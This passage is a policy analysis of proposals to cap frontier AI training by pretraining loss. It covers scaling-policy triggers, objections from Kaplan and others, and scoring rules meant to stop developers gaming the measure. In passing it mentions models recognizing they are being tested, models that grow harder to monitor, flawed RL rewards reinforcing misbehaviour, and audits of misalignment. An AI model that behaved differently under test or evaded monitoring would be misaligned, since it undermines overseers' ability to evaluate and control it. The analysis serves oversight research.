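Effective compute is supposed to solve this problem by accounting for better methods. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new safety evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example of how to track the increase. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but applied it to "risk-relevant domains", and added a separate trigger for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

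OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a factor of two. The April 2025 version instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of the framework's capability thresholds. This leaves more to OpenAI's judgement but doesn't depend on a loss comparison.

A developer that tracks effective compute by loss uses a scaling law, fitted to models trained with the older method, to convert the new model's loss into compute. It then divides this by the effective compute of the last model that went through the full safety evaluations. If the ratio is above the chosen factor, it evaluates the new model. The ratio will be wrong if the developer compares losses per token and the new model's tokenizer differs from that of the older models. For a model with a loss of 1.90 nats per token, the two sets of Chinchilla constants imply that very small changes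 in loss can set off the trigger:

| Trigger | Fall in loss needed (2022 fit) | (2024 refit) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the effective compute | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Four times | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the 2022 constants, a tokenizer that splits the test text into 2.2% more tokens would set off a fourfold trigger even if the model predicted the text no better than before, and one that uses 2.2% fewer tokens would hide a real fourfold increase. Measuring the losses in bits per byte removes this error. The developer can then refit the scaling law in the same unit if it still has the older models or their total code lengths.

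Even a correct comparison of pretraining losses can miss a large change in capability, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3. Their pretraining losses are nearly equal, so a trigger based on loss would probably not have been activated. Anthropic therefore had good reason to add a separate rule for fine-tuning.

### Proposals for a loss limit

In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted widely mandated safety standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

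*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's November essay. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression, so loss can serve as a shared benchmark even if AI systems do much of the development. He wants developers to commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

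According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki also argues that loss has practical advantages. It reflects broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and may be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Downes dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

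That is fair to the extent that the proposal sets no number, but adding one would make it a real limit. The first principle seems harder to express as a loss, because a loss of 0.70 isn't a margin over human ability. Someone would have to use other evidence to judge how capable a model at that loss is likely to be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

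*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four challenges that Pachocki himself acknowledges in his essay: laboratories' losses are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to evaluations that developers can act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he is eager to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and 机器之心 describes them in detail.

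He first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own code, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. They could change how the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, declines at the end of training. They could also add other training objectives, replace next-token prediction with a different objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. A worse loss has almost no commercial effect, because customers don't pay for a low loss.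 But to lower its score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or deliberately misreport the results, which auditors could detect more easily.

His last objection is that a limit would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for that stage, and a mistake in how even one of them rewards a model can strengthen misbehaviour. Kaplan supports this with misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together (lower is better):

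| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger, better base models behaved better, but Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The comparison also varies the base model. To test his objection, Anthropic would have to keep the base model fixed and increase the amount of reinforcement learning.

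However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. He still thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is riskier.

There is some direct evidence that restricting one use of compute shifts it to others. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure computing environments. The Next Web reports that Astra-class models' GPU use fell by 59.2% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This was one week at one company, and the compute moved between types of model, not from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that a limit on pretraining alone would leave a laboratory with a lot of spare compute to use elsewhere.

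### What supporters reply

The best argument for a loss limit is that it accounts for the efficiency gains that compute thresholds miss. Suppose a laboratory reaches some loss with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later reaches the same loss with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second model is well below the American thresholds, but as close to a loss limit as the first. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, makes this argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Tenobrus isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because compute efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

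Kaplan agrees that loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does, because better algorithms have contributed so much. But he objects to using loss as the sole basis for a limit.

Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would make them look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that the essay doesn't make a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that adjusting for the tokenizer isn't hard, but the labs also measure loss on different texts. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's chart, which would already put it far past a limit of 0.70 if the two labs' scales were compared directly.

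Supporters have a partial answer to the objection about reinforcement learning. Ivanov concludes from his finding about open models that a cap on base-model loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading laboratories. Over two years, a capability index would rise by about 14 points instead of 27, a slowdown he says could still be worthwhile. But his data come from a period without a cap, and developers who could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into other improvements.

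### What an enforceable limit would have to specify

A developer near a loss limit would benefit from scoring errors that make its model's loss higher. This reverses the usual incentive, which led participants in the Parameter Golf contest to look for errors that made their losses lower. The rules for a loss limit would therefore have to stop developers from making their models appear worse at prediction than they are.

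A developer could raise a model's measured loss substantially, simply by reserving a tenth of the probability at every step for a token that never occurs. Every real token then gets 90% of its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, that increase would hide about eight months of progress. The developer can block the extra token when people use the model, without making the model perform any worse.

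A developer could also evade a per-token limit by using longer tokens. Making tokens 10% longer raises a model's loss per token from 0.636 to 0.70, which hides about another five months of progress.

None of the published proposals includes detailed scoring rules. The problems described in earlier sections suggest at least these:

| Item | Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The same private mix of prose and code for every developer | Each laboratory chooses text that suits it |
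| Unit | Total bits divided by the UTF-8 bytes of the original files | Longer tokens raise the loss |
| Clean-up | No changes to the text, and a code from which a receiver can recover it exactly | Laboratories in effect predict different texts |
| Context | A fixed number of preceding bytes, with overlapping windows | Short windows raise the loss |
| Tokenizations | The canonical one plus a sample of others | The model hides probability in other spellings |
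| Model | Every base model, including those for internal use, at its lowest loss | Developers submit an early or weakened version |
| Adaptation | A short, standard round of extra training before the test | Odd formats or unused tokens raise the loss |
| Contamination | Tests on fresh text and a search of the training data | Memorized text makes a model seem to cross the limit |
| Measurement | An outside evaluator does the scoring and someone else settles disputes | Developers interpret the rules for themselves |

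The rule about tokenizations would matter more in safety policy than in ordinary comparisons. The gap between canonical and marginal code lengths is usually small because developers train on canonical tokenizations, but a developer could widen it deliberately by splitting the training text in randomly varied ways. If the model then gave the canonical tokenization only 80% of each word's probability, the canonical code length would be 0.32 bits per word too long, which is 7% of a true length of 4.5 bits. Reporting loss in bits per byte would not correct this, but adding up the probabilities of the most likely alternative tokenizations would recover much of the difference.

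The extra training is a version of a check that Larsen and colleagues suggest, in which auditors briefly train a model to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. It would quickly undo the reserved-token trick, since the model would learn that the token never occurs. It would also help with unfamiliar formatting and with a learning rate that the developer hadn't fully lowered. The evaluator would have to train every model on the same amount of text and account for the extra training when setting the limit, because it would lower an honest developer's loss too.

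Contamination has the opposite effect from the other problems, because a model that has memorized part of the test may appear to cross the limit when it hasn't. A developer near the limit therefore has a reason to keep the test text out of its training data, and also a reason to blame contamination for a low loss. An evaluator could check that claim by measuring loss on a second set of documents written after the training cutoff.

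When an evaluator switches to fresh test text, the loss limit has to be adjusted for the new text's difficulty. Suppose the limit is 0.30 bits per byte and the new text is harder to predict. Two reference models scored 0.40 and 0.35 on the old text and score 0.42 and 0.365 on the new one. A straight line through these points puts the new limit at 0.31. Without that adjustment, developers could train slightly stronger models than before without reaching the limit. But older reference models also know less about recent events and software, which raises their losses on the new text and makes the adjusted limit too strict. The evaluator would need several reference models, preferably recent ones with losses close to the limit.

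The measurement doesn't have to be extremely precise. A 1% error in a loss of 0.70 is 0.007 nats, or about 16 days of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. The same error could change an estimate of effective compute severalfold. A loss limit avoids that problem because it doesn't require converting loss into compute.

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, but they note that Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. They could score unreleased models, which matters because both companies' lowest published losses belong to internal models. But running the test on a laboratory's computers would expose the text to the laboratory, so the evaluators might have to hold most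 of it back and use each part only once.

### Evasions that remain

Even with these rules, a developer could move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan warns. The evaluator would then score the base model before it received that training. Scoring the finished model as well would not reliably reveal the improvement, because post-training usually raises a model's loss on ordinary text. Judging by the results of Li and colleagues, a short round of extra training probably wouldn't reverse that increase.

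A developer could also stop using next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in masked words, and doubt that everyone would agree on which changes count as gaming the limit. Some of these models don't directly provide the probability of a whole text, and an estimate may give only an upper bound on the code length. A model's true loss could then be below the limit while its reported loss is above it. The simplest rule would be to count a model as compliant only if an evaluator can calculate its loss accurately, but that would also penalize developers who changed their methods for other reasons.

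A limit on average loss can also miss specialized models. Suppose the limit is 0.45 bits per byte on a test set that is half prose and half code. A model that scores 0.65 on prose and 0.30 on code complies because its average, 0.475, is above the limit. Yet it may be better at programming than a model that scores 0.50 and 0.38, which breaks the limit with an average of 0.44. Separate limits for prose and code would catch the first model, but not one trained mainly for a skill missing from the test set.

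A loss limit also doesn't stop a laboratory from discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that could leak or let developers catch up quickly when the limit ends. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year and a limit lasts two years, the first unrestricted training run could use 7.8 times as much effective compute as before on the same hardware. They would prefer a limit that also restricted algorithmic progress. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues instead for caps on compute or delays before laboratories use new models. Larsen and colleagues point out that those measures also create overhangs, because laboratories could return the compute to capability research or release a stock of stronger models.

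Reinforcement learning remains the largest gap in a loss limit. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the limit. They still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because the limit would slow development somewhat and developers could amend the standard as they found its weaknesses.

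Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished system. According to 机器之心, these would include a broad capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. He also supports a cooling-off period of some days between training a new frontier model and using it for capability research, to give evaluators time to test the model after reinforcement learning.
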